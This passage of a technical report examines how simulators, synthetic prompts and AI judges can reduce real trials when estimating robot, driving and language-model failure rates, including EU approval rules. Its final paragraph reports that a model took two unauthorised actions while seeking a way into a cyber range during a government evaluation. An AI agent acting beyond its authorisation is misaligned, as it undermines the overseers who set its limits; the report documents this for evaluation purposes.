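To raise the correlation, they gave the policy the same random seed in both settings. They also ran each simulated case from 20 positions within a 2-centimetre square around the real starting position and averaged the scores. Averaging reduces noise in the simulated score but not in the real one. Repeated real trials from the same position sometimes end differently because of randomness in the policy or small changes in lighting and placement. If a policy had exactly a 70% chance of success from every position, even a perfect simulator could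 not predict which trials would fail, and PPI would not reduce the number of real trials needed.

### What the fourth starting position explains

The two experiments with π0 differ only in whether they include a fourth starting position, which was difficult both in reality and in simulation. If all four positions are equally likely, the averages of 0.825 with it and 0.983 without it imply that π0 scored only about 0.35 from that position. The simulator may therefore have been useful mainly for showing that this position is harder than the others.

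A developer could use that information without a simulator by running exactly 15 real trials from each position instead of choosing positions at random. The average would then no longer depend on how often the hard position happened to be chosen. Based on the published figures, this would reduce the variance per trial from 0.138 to about 0.063, which is lower than the 0.090 that SureSim achieved with the simulator. Balancing the real trials requires no extra work, so it is a fairer baseline than random selection. Developers could also combine it with PPI, but the additional benefit might be small, as in the experiment with three positions.

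The real experiments can't show whether the intervals contain the true mean, because nobody knows it. Badithela and colleagues therefore checked coverage on artificial scores with a known mean. In every setting, SureSim's intervals reached the required coverage over 100 independent repetitions. The researchers also treated one version of their simulator as reality and another, with different lighting, as the simulator. The correlation between the two was about 0.97, much higher than in any of the real experiments.

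### Whether the additional cases match the paired ones

The guarantee requires the paired and additional situations to be independent draws from one distribution. In the worked example, this would hold if the developer had drawn all 1,060 situations from the same pool and chosen 60 of them at random for real trials. Badithela and colleagues could not do this because there is no collection of thousands of real objects with matching 3D models. They took the additional objects from RoboCASA, a library of 3D models for simulated kitchens, and removed those without a counterpart among the real objects.

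The 2,100 library objects have no real originals, so the real-to-sim mapping could not have produced their models. These models came from artists, other internet sources, and a program that generates objects from text, whereas the paired models came from photographs. The simulator's average error cancels only if both samples have the same average score in simulation. If the library objects are harder to grasp, the estimate will be too low by the difference in average simulated score.

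A developer can check this without any real trials, because both averages come from the simulator. For the tomato policy, the average simulated score was 0.188 on the paired objects and 0.174 on the library objects, and for π0 with three positions it was 0.932 and 0.928. The gap was larger for π0 with four positions, at 0.820 and 0.772, and it lowers the estimate from 0.825, the average of the real trials, to 0.777. A rough calculation from the published variances, which treats the 120 objects as independent, gives the difference a standard error of about two percentage points. Chance could explain a gap of nearly five points, but a real difference between the two sets of objects is more likely.

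In this case, the error would make the policy look worse than it is, which is the safe direction. Easier library objects would have made it look better. More simulations would make either error more serious, because the interval would shrink around the wrong value. Badithela and colleagues state the assumption and support it with histograms that show a "qualitative similarity" between the two sets of scores. A safety case would need a stronger argument, or a design that avoids the problem. Such a design is easy when the situations differ only in properties that a program can generate, such as starting positions, because the developer can draw every situation from one list.

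Badithela and colleagues assume that the 120 real objects are a random sample of kitchen objects in general, but most of them are toys. PPI corrects for the difference between simulated and real toys, but not for the difference between toys and heavy pans. The representativeness claim therefore still has to cover how well the objects chosen for the real trials represent those the robot will meet in use.

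### What has to stay fixed

A rectifier applies to one policy, one simulator and one set of conditions. Retraining the policy can change both its real and simulated scores, so the developer needs new real trials.

If the developer changes the simulator, the real scores remain valid and only the simulated half of each pair has to be repeated. But the developer must not choose the version of the simulator that agrees best with the paired trials, because the measured error would then be too small. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore require the predictions to be independent of the data that correct them. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible in simulation. The rectifier removes any resulting overestimate, provided they did not use the paired real scores to make the adjustment.

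If only the frequency of each situation changes, the developer can reweight the paired differences. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on census data with a sample in which women were four times as likely to appear as men. With predictions, they needed 177 labelled cases instead of 282. Like any reweighting, this can't correct a response mismatch, such as one caused by a worn gripper or a more slippery table.

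### Why rare failures are the hard case

Safety cases usually concern rare failures, where the condition on the variance is hardest to meet. Suppose that each trial either succeeds or fails and that the true failure rate is p. The simulator gives the wrong outcome in a share e of cases, with the same error rate for real successes and real failures. The difference between the two outcomes is then 1 or −1 in a share e of cases and 0 in the rest, which gives it a variance of

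e − e²(1 − 2p)².

The variance of the real outcomes alone is p(1 − p). Setting the two equal gives the error rate above which PPI cannot improve on the real trials alone, even with unlimited simulations.

| True failure rate | The simulator's error rate must be below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |

For rare failures, the e² term is negligible and the condition becomes e < p, so the simulator must give the wrong outcome less often than the robot fails. If the robot fails once in 1,000 trials, a simulator that gives the right outcome 99% of the time makes the variance about ten times larger. A developer can limit this increase by giving the simulated results less weight, as some evaluations of automated driving do, but such a simulator still adds very little information.

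A simulator can have a low error rate and still be useless. If the real robot fails in 0.1% of cases, a simulator in which it never fails is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, but it is useless because its outcomes never vary. A simulator's usefulness depends on whether its failures also happen in reality. It makes an error when it misses a real failure or produces a false alarm, which is a failure in a situation where the real robot succeeds. Together, these errors are less common than real failures only if the simulator reproduces more real failures than it produces false alarms, which means that more than half of the simulated failures must also occur in reality, in the same situations.

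In the experiment with π0 and three starting positions, the robot rarely failed, and its average real score was 0.983. The simulated scores had no useful relation to the real ones. The difference between simulated and real scores had about twice the variance of the real scores alone.

If no real trial fails, PPI cannot improve the bound. As calculated earlier, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, or about 5% for 60 trials. Suppose all 60 simulated copies also succeed, and the policy fails in 0.05% of a million further simulations. Every paired difference is zero, so the normal formula treats the rectifier as exactly zero and gives a failure rate of 0.05%, plus or minus 0.004 percentage points.

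That result is far too confident. The real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the rate at which the robot fails in reality but succeeds in simulation. The paired sample contains no such failures, but 60 pairs are only enough to show that their rate is below about 5%. The corrected upper limit is therefore about 5.05%, slightly higher than the limit from the real trials alone.

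Without an assumption about the simulator, no method can use n failure-free real trials to put a 95% upper limit on the real failure rate much below 3/n. Suppose that real failures are unrelated to simulated ones and occur in slightly less than 3/n of trials. The chance that all n real trials succeed is then above 5%. A method that always set its upper limit below the true rate after n failure-free trials would be wrong more than 5% of the time. Without such an assumption, a simulator therefore does not reduce the roughly 3,000 failure-free real trials needed to support a failure rate below 0.1%.

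PPI can help once the real sample is large enough to contain failures. Suppose that a robot fails 20 times in 20,000 real trials, and that the simulator reproduces 16 of those failures and adds four false alarms. Simulation and reality then disagree in eight trials, and the variance of the estimate is 60% lower than without the simulator. Badithela and colleagues suggest, as future work, concentrating real trials in the situations where simulation and reality differ most. For rare failures, this might help more than running additional simulations, but the estimate would have to account for some situations being sampled more often than others.

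### Betting on the next real trial

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, propose an alternative that needs no paired sample. Their estimate is a weighted average of real scores only, and simulators affect it only through the weights. It works as follows:

1. Each of several simulators supplies a predicted mean and variance for the real score. The method combines them into a single mean m and variance v, with more weight for simulators that predicted earlier real scores well.
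2. Before each real trial, the method compares m with the current estimate τ. If m is higher, it bets that the next score will be above τ, and if m is lower, that it will be below. The size of the bet is b = λ|m − τ|/v, up to a maximum of 1, where λ is a caution factor between 0 and 1.
3. After the trial, an imaginary wealth that started at 1 grows or shrinks by the fraction b|y − τ|, where y is the real score.
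4. The new estimate is the average of all real scores so far, weighted by the size of the bets.

If m is 0.6, τ is 0.5, v is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, the bet is 0.5. If every bet were 1, the result would be the ordinary average. The rule for sizing bets comes from John Kelly's 1950s work on how gamblers can make their money grow fastest.

Mahboob and colleagues derive the condition under which this estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the ordinary average of n trials:

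σ²/n − Σ w_t² σ_t² > (Σ w_t β_t)².

w_t is trial t's share of the total weight, σ² is the variance of the real scores, σ_t² is the variance of the score in trial t given its weight, and β_t is the average amount by which scores with that weight differ from the true mean. The left side is the reduction in variance, and the right side is the squared bias.

If the weights did not depend on the scores, every σ_t² would equal σ². The left side could then never be positive, because equal weights minimize the sum of w_t². Any gain must therefore come from weights that depend on the scores. They do so because the bets become small once a score has moved τ close to m. The estimate then changes little, so it tends to settle near the simulators' prediction. This helps if the prediction is close to the truth and biases the estimate if it isn't, whereas PPI remains unbiased with any simulator.

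The growth of the imaginary wealth indicates whether the simulators are informative. If the bets have no real advantage, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ending at 20 or more. The proof uses the same inequality as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's intervals. Mahboob and colleagues warn that a wealth of 20 does not mean the estimate has a 95% chance of being better than the ordinary average.

The method was tested on a small robot arm that moved a bucket to a target 102 millimetres away. Each trial measured how far from the target the bucket ended up. To keep the trials independent, the robot was restarted and left to cool for at least a minute each time. The "simulators" were sets of simple probability distributions unrelated to the robot. Most sets gave a more accurate estimate than the ordinary average, particularly in later trials, but a set deliberately skewed towards low values did not.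 This is consistent with the idea that the estimate settles near the simulators' prediction.

This test provides limited evidence. Mahboob and colleagues ran 119 real trials and used their average as the true value. They then evaluated the method on 90 overlapping series of 30 trials each from the same data, so the 90 results are far from independent. In a second test, with a simulated humanoid robot, one fixed version of the simulator stood in for reality. Estimates from a set of ten other versions with different physical parameters were poor at first, but in later trials they were better than those from the simple distributions.

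The paper also compares its method with its own reimplementation of SureSim on the humanoid task. With 30 paired trials and 20 additional simulations, SureSim was less accurate than the ordinary average. That budget is too small for a fair test, because in the two-stage version an average of 20 simulations has more sampling error than an average of 30 real trials, even if the simulator is perfect. With 3,200 additional simulations, SureSim beat the ordinary average and did about as well as the betting method.

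The comparison covers only the accuracy of the estimates. Mahboob and colleagues acknowledge that PPI's main strength is its intervals with guaranteed coverage. Their own method gives a single number without an interval, so a developer could not use it alone to show that a failure rate is below a required limit. Their robot tests also measured positioning and speed errors, which vary from trial to trial, so they give no evidence about failures that occur once in 1,000 trials.

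## Automated driving: simulator data in performance estimates and in approval

Serious crashes are too rare for road tests alone to show how often an automated driving system causes them. In the United States, roughly one person dies in traffic for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, a developer would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a system is no worse than this rate. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 1,000 miles a day, would need about eight years, and a major software change could require starting again. Developers therefore use simulators, either to estimate the crash rate or to get more precise estimates from a limited number of real drives.

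### Rare-event simulation

A simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic has the same problem as the road, because nearly every run ends safely. Importance sampling avoids this by simulating dangerous situations much more often than they occur and giving each of them a smaller weight. If a situation x has probability p(x) in traffic and q(x) in the simulated sample, the estimate from N runs is

crash rate ≈ (1/N) Σ c(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i),

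where c is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard at short range in one of every 100,000 encounters, half of these encounters end in a crash, and no others do. The crash rate is then five in a million. If the developer makes half of the simulated encounters hard-braking ones, 1,000 runs produce about 250 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is also five in a million, with a standard error of about 5%. Without importance sampling, the same precision would take about 67 million runs.

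The estimate is accurate only if p(x), the model of traffic, is accurate. If drivers brake hard in three of every 100,000 encounters, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and the 1,000 runs would not reveal this error, which is an input mismatch. Badithela and colleagues cite a 2018 study by O'Kelly and others that used importance sampling to give statistical confidence in the safety of a self-driving policy. Badithela and colleagues consider real-world tests the gold standard, because the real distribution of environments is hard to model and errors in modeling it bias the guarantee.

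Scenario-based testing also focuses on high-risk situations, often without estimating how common they are. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) list unresolved questions about it, including when to stop testing, how much risk remains afterwards, and how the simulator's fidelity affects the safety claim.

### Control variates

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, start from real drives and use simulation to make the resulting estimate more precise. They rely on log replay, in which a simulator reconstructs a scene from a recorded drive and the driving software drives through it again. Each real drive then has a real score F, such as the shortest distance to another vehicle, and a simulated score G. The developer has n such pairs, plus k further recorded scenes with only a simulated score G′. The estimate of the average real score is

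(1/n) Σ (F_i − βG_i) + (1/k) Σ βG′_j.

The simulated score is a control variate, a correlated quantity used to reduce the variance of an estimate. If the n real drives happened to have lighter traffic than usual, their simulated distances will be larger than those in the other k scenes, and the formula lowers the estimate to compensate. The weight β sets the size of the correction. Setting β = 0 gives the average of the real drives, and β = 1 gives the PPI estimate from the previous section.

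The variance is smallest when

β = k/(n + k) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G),

where Cov is the covariance. With this weight, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² k/(n + k)),

where σ² is the variance of the real scores and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores.

Choosing the weight removes PPI's main weakness, which is that it can increase the variance when real and simulated scores are weakly correlated. When the scores have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.3, PPI with unlimited simulations increases the variance by 40%, while the best weight reduces it by 9%. At a correlation of 0.7, PPI reduces the variance by 40% and the best weight reduces it by 49%. In theory, therefore, using a simulator never increases the variance if the developer knows the best weight.

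Luo and colleagues also try to raise the correlation by training a small neural network, the metric correlator function, to predict the real score from the simulated scores and features of the scene. They can't use the same pairs for both training and the estimate, so the network has to improve the correlation enough to make up for the smaller sample. Data from other kinds of scene can replace some of the training pairs.

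They tested this on nuPlan, a driving dataset with two kinds of simulation. Other road users follow fixed paths in one kind and react to the car in the other, which takes more computation. For one measure of path error near long vehicles, 350 reactive runs combined with fixed-path runs gave as precise an estimate as 715 reactive runs alone. With the network, 303 reactive runs were enough. Both settings were simulated, so the test covers the statistics but not the gap between a simulator and the road.

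### What 138 real drives and 781 simulations achieved

Luo and colleagues compared simulated with real driving, using an internal simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes with neural networks. The same driving policy produced the real and simulated results. They had 138 pairs of real and simulated results and 781 additional simulations for intersections, and 75 pairs and 423 additional simulations for curved roads.

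| Scenes | Metric | Average, real drives only | Average, with simulation | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | Closest distance | 10.56 | 9.59 | 82.9% |
| Curved roads | Closest distance | 10.77 | 11.94 | 69.5% |
| Intersections | Distance from lane centre | 0.707 | 0.692 | 81.7% |
| Curved roads | Distance from lane centre | 0.638 | 0.665 | 74.3% |

For the closest distance at intersections, the reported correlation is 0.995, and by the paper's calculation a developer without the simulator would need 807 real drives to get an equally narrow interval.

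With n = 138 and k = 781, the formula's factor k/(n + k) is 0.850. Multiplying it by 0.995² gives a predicted variance reduction of 84.1%, close to the reported 82.9%. The predicted reduction is equivalent to using about 870 real drives, and the reported reduction to using 807. With a perfect simulator, each simulated scene would count as one real drive, so the maximum is 919, the total number of real and simulated scenes.

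On curved roads, the reported reduction implies a correlation of about 0.90 for the closest distance. The 75 real drives and 423 simulations were together equivalent to about 246 real drives, roughly half the total number of scenes. A correlation of 0.90 leaves about 19% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1% for a correlation of 0.995.

### Whether the additional scenes match the real drives

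The calculation assumes that the real drives and the additional scenes are all drawn independently from the distribution the system will meet in operation. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often fails, since developers tend to collect "interesting" or safety-critical scenes. If the additional scenes have heavier traffic than normal, their average simulated distance will be too short, and the estimate will be wrong by β times that shortfall. The variance formula does not include this error, so the interval does not widen to reflect it.

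The published averages allow a rough check of whether both sets of scenes came from one distribution. At intersections, simulation lowered the estimated closest distance by 0.98. If the distributions matched, this correction would have a standard deviation of about 0.93 (the square root of the difference between the two reported variances). On curved roads, simulation raised the estimate by 1.17, and the corresponding standard deviation is about 0.99. Corrections of that size could easily arise by chance. But the check would also fail to detect a mismatch that shifted the estimate by 0.5, which is more than the standard error of 0.42 reported for the method at intersections.

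Matching scenes are easier to find with log replay than in the SureSim experiments with kitchen objects, because any recorded drive can be turned into a simulation. Luo and colleagues suggest using recordings from tests of other systems or from human drivers. When the current policy was driving during the recording, its simulated car stays close to the recorded path, and the simulator mostly has to reproduce images that the cameras captured. But if another system or a human was driving, the policy may take a different path, so the simulator has to generate new views and predict how other road users would have reacted. Its errors could then be larger or of a different kind in the additional scenes than in the paired ones, and the paired drives would not reveal this.

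The safest design is to list routes and times, choose the real drives at random from that list, and record the additional scenes from the rest. If the recordings already exist, the developer can at least compare the two sets by road type, traffic density, speed and weather before using them.

### What the closest distance says about crashes

A system can keep a larger average distance to the nearest vehicle than another system and still crash more often. For example, a system that usually keeps 12 metres away but hits another car once in 1,000 scenes has a larger average than one that always keeps 10 metres away.

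The high correlation is also weaker evidence about near misses than it seems. The reported variance implies that the closest distance at intersections has a standard deviation of about 12 across scenes, presumably in metres, more than the average of 10.6. Distances can't be negative, so scenes with very distant traffic must account for much of this spread. A simulator can reach a correlation of 0.995 largely by getting these scenes roughly right. Its predictions can still have a typical error of 12 × √(1 − 0.995²), or about 1.2 metres. An error of that size could make two cars that really pass 1 metre apart collide in the simulation.

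The nuPlan tests included a measure closer to a crash, the share of runs in which the car came within one second of a collision. At intersections, the correlation between the two kinds of simulation was about 0.43 for this measure. With the 565 paired and 1,320 additional runs in that test, the formula gives a variance reduction of only about 13% without the neural network.

Luo and colleagues state that their method concerns averages. They describe it as one part of validation, alongside tests of known failure modes and measures of extreme outcomes, and suggest extending it to the latter in future work.

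### The cost of estimating the weight

In practice the best weight is unknown, so the developer has to estimate the covariance from the real drives, and with few drives the estimate is poor. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much accuracy is lost as a result in PPI++, the version of PPI with an estimated weight. For averages, PPI++ is the same method as Sim2Val's. Earlier work had claimed that PPI++ always improves on using the real data alone, but the proof applies only as the number of real cases grows without limit.

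If real and simulated scores follow a joint normal distribution and simulations are unlimited, PPI++ has a smaller variance than the real data alone only if the correlation is greater than

1/√(n − 2).

This applies when the developer uses the same n real cases to estimate both the weight and the average. With cross-fitting, the developer instead splits the real cases into two halves, uses each half to estimate the weight for the other, and averages the two results. Each weight then comes from only n/2 cases, so the required correlation rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2).

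| Real cases | Required correlation, one sample | Required correlation, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 138 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The driving simulator's correlations of 0.9 and above easily meet these modest requirements. A simulator that fails to meet them adds little variance. If it is completely uninformative, cross-fitting increases the variance by 11% with 20 real cases and by 1% with 200.

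More seriously, a developer who uses one sample for everything cannot detect the loss. The usual variance estimate subtracts a term that depends on the squared covariance, which is never negative, so the method always appears to help. Mani and colleagues prove that the estimated variance is below that of the real data alone even when the true variance is above it.

In Sim2Val's test with a four-legged robot, for example, the score was the error in following a commanded velocity, and the correlation across 200 pairs was 0.073. Adding 400 simulations reduced the reported variance by 0.3%, as the formula predicts for that correlation. But 0.073 is almost equal to the correlation required for 200 cases. With so few pairs, it is also indistinguishable from zero, so the true effect could just as well have been a small increase in variance.

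In the same test, training the metric correlator function on 50 of the pairs raised the correlation to 0.62. Luo and colleagues calculate that 145 pairs would then match 200 real trials without simulation, and conclude that working without simulation would take 38% more real trials. That comparison leaves out the 50 training pairs. When they are counted, the method needs 195 real trials instead of 200.

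### Intervals that are too narrow

Underestimating the variance makes the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein structure data, where predictions from the AlphaFold model had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. With 20 labelled cases, the intervals from the one-sample version contained the true average only 87% of the time, less often than with cross-fitting or with the labels alone. The correlation was far above the required level, so the estimated average was more precise than without predictions, but the interval was still too narrow.

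Badithela and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared Sim2Val's method with SureSim. On artificial data with 100 pairs and a correlation of 0.97, Sim2Val's control-variate intervals lost coverage as the number of simulated cases grew, and at the less strict confidence levels coverage fell below the required level. This loss of coverage occurred in the settings where the intervals were narrower than SureSim's, so their apparent advantage came with a loss of the guarantee.

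Sim2Val offers several ways to turn a variance into an interval. The version that Badithela and colleagues tested uses Chebyshev's inequality. For a permitted error α, the interval extends 1/√α standard deviations on each side. This is 4.5 standard deviations for 95% confidence and 100 for 99.99%, compared with 2.0 and 3.9 under a normal approximation. At 99.99%, the level in the stop-sign example at the start of the report, the Chebyshev interval will usually be too wide to be useful. The normal approximation gives a narrower interval, but it is least reliable with few real cases.

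Cross-fitting is therefore sensible whenever the real sample is small. Luo and colleagues mention the option of using separate data for the weight, and describe the bias from using one sample as very small. They are probably right about the bias in the average, but the effect on the interval's width can be larger.

### A simulator for crashes

In the previous section's example, a robot failed once in 1,000 trials, a simulator gave the right outcome 99% of the time, and PPI made the variance about ten times larger. For a car that crashes in one of every 1,000 scenes and an equally accurate simulator, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes is about 0.30, and the best weight is about 0.09. Using that weight with unlimited simulations reduces the variance by about 9%.

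To get even this benefit, the developer has to estimate the weight from real crashes. Crash data are far from normally distributed, so the 1/√(n − 2) rule does not apply, but Mani and colleagues also give an exact formula for other distributions. In this example, cross-fitting starts to improve on the real data alone at about 2,200 real scenes, which would contain about two crashes on average. By 22,000 scenes, the reduction is about 8%.

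Like the normal formula for PPI, Sim2Val's formulas fail if the real drives include no crash. The estimated weight is then zero, so the simulations have no influence. A developer who applied the formulas mechanically to 138 crash-free drives would report a crash rate of zero with no uncertainty, although the data support only an upper limit of about 2% per scene.

### Two methods from 2026

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to simulate each real drive. It trains a neural network to predict the real score from a description of the scene, using data such as test results from another city, an earlier version of the software or a different vehicle. These data need not match the current drives one to one. The network then replaces the simulator. The estimate is the network's average prediction over many unlabelled scenes, corrected by its average error on a sample of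 real drives.

An advantage of this method is that the training data need not represent the operational domain, because they affect only the quality of the predictions. The unlabelled scenes and the real drives used for the correction must still come from that domain, and those real drives must be separate from the training data. Unlabelled scenes are relatively easy to collect, for example from human drivers. The largest reduction in variance across the driving and robot tests was 38.4%, equivalent to having about 1.6 times as many real cases.

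Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, point out that the guarantee for X4Val's intervals holds only for large samples. They propose an interval that is valid for samples of any size and with any simulator. It extends the betting method from the previous section, which they had developed with Mahboob and which gave an estimate without an interval. The gambler now starts with a wealth of 1 for every candidate value μ of the true average and bets against it, as in Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's intervals, but uses the simulators to choose the stakes:

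1. As before, the method combines the simulators' predictions into a mean m and a variance v for the real score.
2. Before each real trial, the gambler chooses the stake λ = κ(m − μ)/(v + (m − μ)²), where κ is a caution factor of at most 1. A limit on λ keeps the wealth positive.
3. After the trial, which gives a score y between 0 and 1, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(y − μ).
4. For a 95% interval, the method rules out μ once the wealth reaches 20.

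A bet against the true average is fair whatever the simulators predicted, so the guarantee of the earlier intervals also applies here. Inaccurate simulators lead to poor bets and a wider interval, but the interval remains valid. The developer can also check the interval after every trial and stop at any time.

Chen and Weng tested the method on synthetic data and on measurements from a humanoid robot, a four-legged robot and a mobile robot arm, but not on cars. The intervals were on average 52% narrower than those from nine other methods, and 32% narrower with at most 30 trials. These are averages over the nine methods, so the advantage over the best of them may be smaller.

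For crashes, the method has the same 3/n limit as PPI, even with perfect simulators. Because λ is capped, the wealth grows by a factor of less than 1/(1 − μ) after each crash-free trial, so it can reach 20 after n such trials only if μ is greater than about 3/n.

### Simulation evidence in approval

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the European Union's technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use simulation as part of their evidence if they show that the whole chain of simulation software is credible. The credibility assessment covers the management of the simulations, the experience of the staff, the origin of the input data, the correctness of the code, the uncertainty of the results and their agreement with physical tests. The United Nations' guidelines for validating automated driving contain a very similar assessment.

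The manufacturer chooses the quantities to compare between simulation and physical tests, the statistical measure of agreement and the scenarios. The scenarios should cover as much as possible of the operational domain in which it uses simulation. The manufacturer can validate models of the sensors, vehicle and surroundings separately, and can also validate the integrated system.

The regulation sets no numerical tolerance for the difference between simulated and physical results. The manufacturer has to define the required accuracy and justify it to the approval authority. The regulation does give an indicative figure for the risk, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate directly would take about 30 million hours without a death.

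Leaving the tolerance open is reasonable, because no single figure could suit every use of a simulator. A brake model may need to be accurate to within a few centimetres for a parking system, but can be far less accurate for a motorway system that keeps large distances. However, an open tolerance also lets a simulator pass the assessment on a measure unrelated to the safety claim. A good correlation or a small average error does not limit the error in a rare failure rate, so the authority has to ask what the manufacturer will conclude from the simulations before it can judge the tolerance.

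European rules also require manufacturers to test reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios, including ones not observed in real traffic. Simulation is well suited to this and can show whether the system copes with such a scenario. But nobody has measured how often an unobserved scenario occurs, so the manufacturer has to assume a frequency before the result can contribute to a crash rate.

How accurate a simulator appears depends on the measure used to compare it with physical tests. Suppose a car needs to detect an obstacle at least 50 metres away to stop in time. In physical tests in rain, the detection distance averages 80 metres with a standard deviation of 10. In simulated rain, the average is 83 metres with a standard deviation of 8. The averages differ by less than 4%, which many engineers would accept. But if both distributions are normal, the car detects the obstacle too late in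 about 0.135% of real cases and 0.0019% of simulated ones, so the simulator understates the failure rate by a factor of about 70.

With about 100 physical measurements, the manufacturer could only just detect the difference in standard deviations. Directly comparing the rates of late detection would take thousands of measurements. With 100, there is an 87% chance that none of the real detections would come too late.

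## Language models and agents: failure rates from generated prompts and simulated environments

Language models answer questions in chatbots and work as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. A safety test of such a model estimates how often it does something harmful, such as helping with a crime or attacking a computer without permission. Another language model can write the test's prompts, judge the answers, or simulate the computers and people that an agent deals with, and each of these synthetic parts requires its own representativeness claim.

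| Synthetic part | What the developer has to show | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The mix of requests matches the operational domain | A sample of real requests |
| Verdicts | The judge's average error on this model's answers is known | Human labels on a random subset of the answers |
| Environment | The agent acts in the simulation as it would with real systems | Real runs in the same situations |

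An unrepresentative set of prompts is an input mismatch, and an environment that changes the agent's behaviour causes a response mismatch. A judge's mistakes are errors in measuring the outcome that would remain even if every prompt were real.

### Human labels correct the judge but not the prompts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can correct for a biased judge. The judge's verdicts replace the simulated outcomes, and human labels on a random subset of the answers replace the real trials. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare PPI with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, an older method common in medical statistics, and prove that PPI has the smaller variance in large samples. The Rogan–Gladen estimator estimates the true failure rate as (p − f)/(s − f), where the judge flags a share s of the real failures, a share f of the acceptable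 answers and a share p of all answers. Both methods need the labelled answers to be a random subset, because people who check only the flagged answers will never find a failure that the judge missed.

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 4% of difficult ones. If 1% of the generated prompts are difficult, the test failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 4% = 0.139%. If 5% of the prompts in the field are difficult, the field failure rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%, more than twice as high.

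These figures assume that the judge makes no errors. A judge that catches 90% of failures but also flags 0.5% of acceptable answers would give a failure rate of 0.62% on the generated prompts, mostly because of false alarms. With enough human labels, PPI corrects the estimate to 0.139% but not to 0.295%, because the labelled answers come from the same generated prompts, and more labels only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

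A developer who knows that 5% of field prompts are difficult can reweight the results to match, as with snow in the braking example. The reweighted rate will still be wrong if real difficult prompts are harder than the generated ones.

### A judge can at most halve the need for labels

People are slow and expensive, so it matters how many labels a judge can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit for tests in which each answer is either acceptable or not and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. A developer can combine a random labelled sample with any number of judged answers, but no unbiased method of doing so multiplies the effective number of labels by more than

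1/(1 − ρ²).

The control variates used in automated driving reach the same factor when the weight is ideal and simulations are unlimited. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right in at least half of all cases but no more often than the tested model gives an acceptable answer. The factor is then at most 2, so the developer still needs at least half of the labels.

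Dorner and colleagues were considering a new model that is better than its judge at the task. When failures are rare, however, the limit applies much more widely. If a model answers acceptably in 99.9% of cases, the limit applies to every judge that is wrong in 0.1% of cases or more, even one that is very good at recognising harmful answers. A judge that caught every failure and raised one false alarm per failure would nearly halve the number of labels needed. The judge in the example above is right in 99.5% of cases, but its ρ² is 0.18, so it reduces the number of labels needed by 18%.

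High agreement with human labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge is useful, as a low error rate was for a simulator of rare robot failures. Dorner and colleagues prove that at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%, a judge can give the correct failure rate on average and still not reduce the number of human labels needed.

The judge's bias can also differ from one model to the next, so each model needs its own labels. Suppose an older model's answers are used as the answer key for two-option questions, and every newer model is right wherever the key is right. The newer models then disagree with the key only where they are right and it is wrong, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score and the ranking is the reverse of the true order.

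Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving factor on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts and GPT-4 compared chatbots' answers. The factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the factor, in one further case to slightly above 2.

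Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem still applies to better judges because it depends on how the judge compares with the tested model. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general version, in which a judge that makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the tested model can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 2/ε. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could therefore reduce the labels by up to 95%. If the tested model fails once in 1,000 answers, that judge could be wrong only once in 10,000.

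Later work has mostly refined the limit. Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no outcomes, PPI with the best weight already has the smallest possible variance in large samples, so a better formula will not avoid the limit. For graded scores, a flexible curve that predicts the human score from the judge's score can improve on a single weight. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of correct and false alarms into the estimate and allows them to vary between groups of answers. Outside knowledge of these rates could reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, because the developer would no longer have to estimate the rates. But the developer would have to show that the known rates are representative of the judge's performance on the new model's answers.

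### Attacks in a simulated environment

An agent's test environment may be synthetic too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, normally uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent tries to break into. Earlier in 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two such ranges, with live internet access. OpenAI confirms that its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions while looking for a way into the range.

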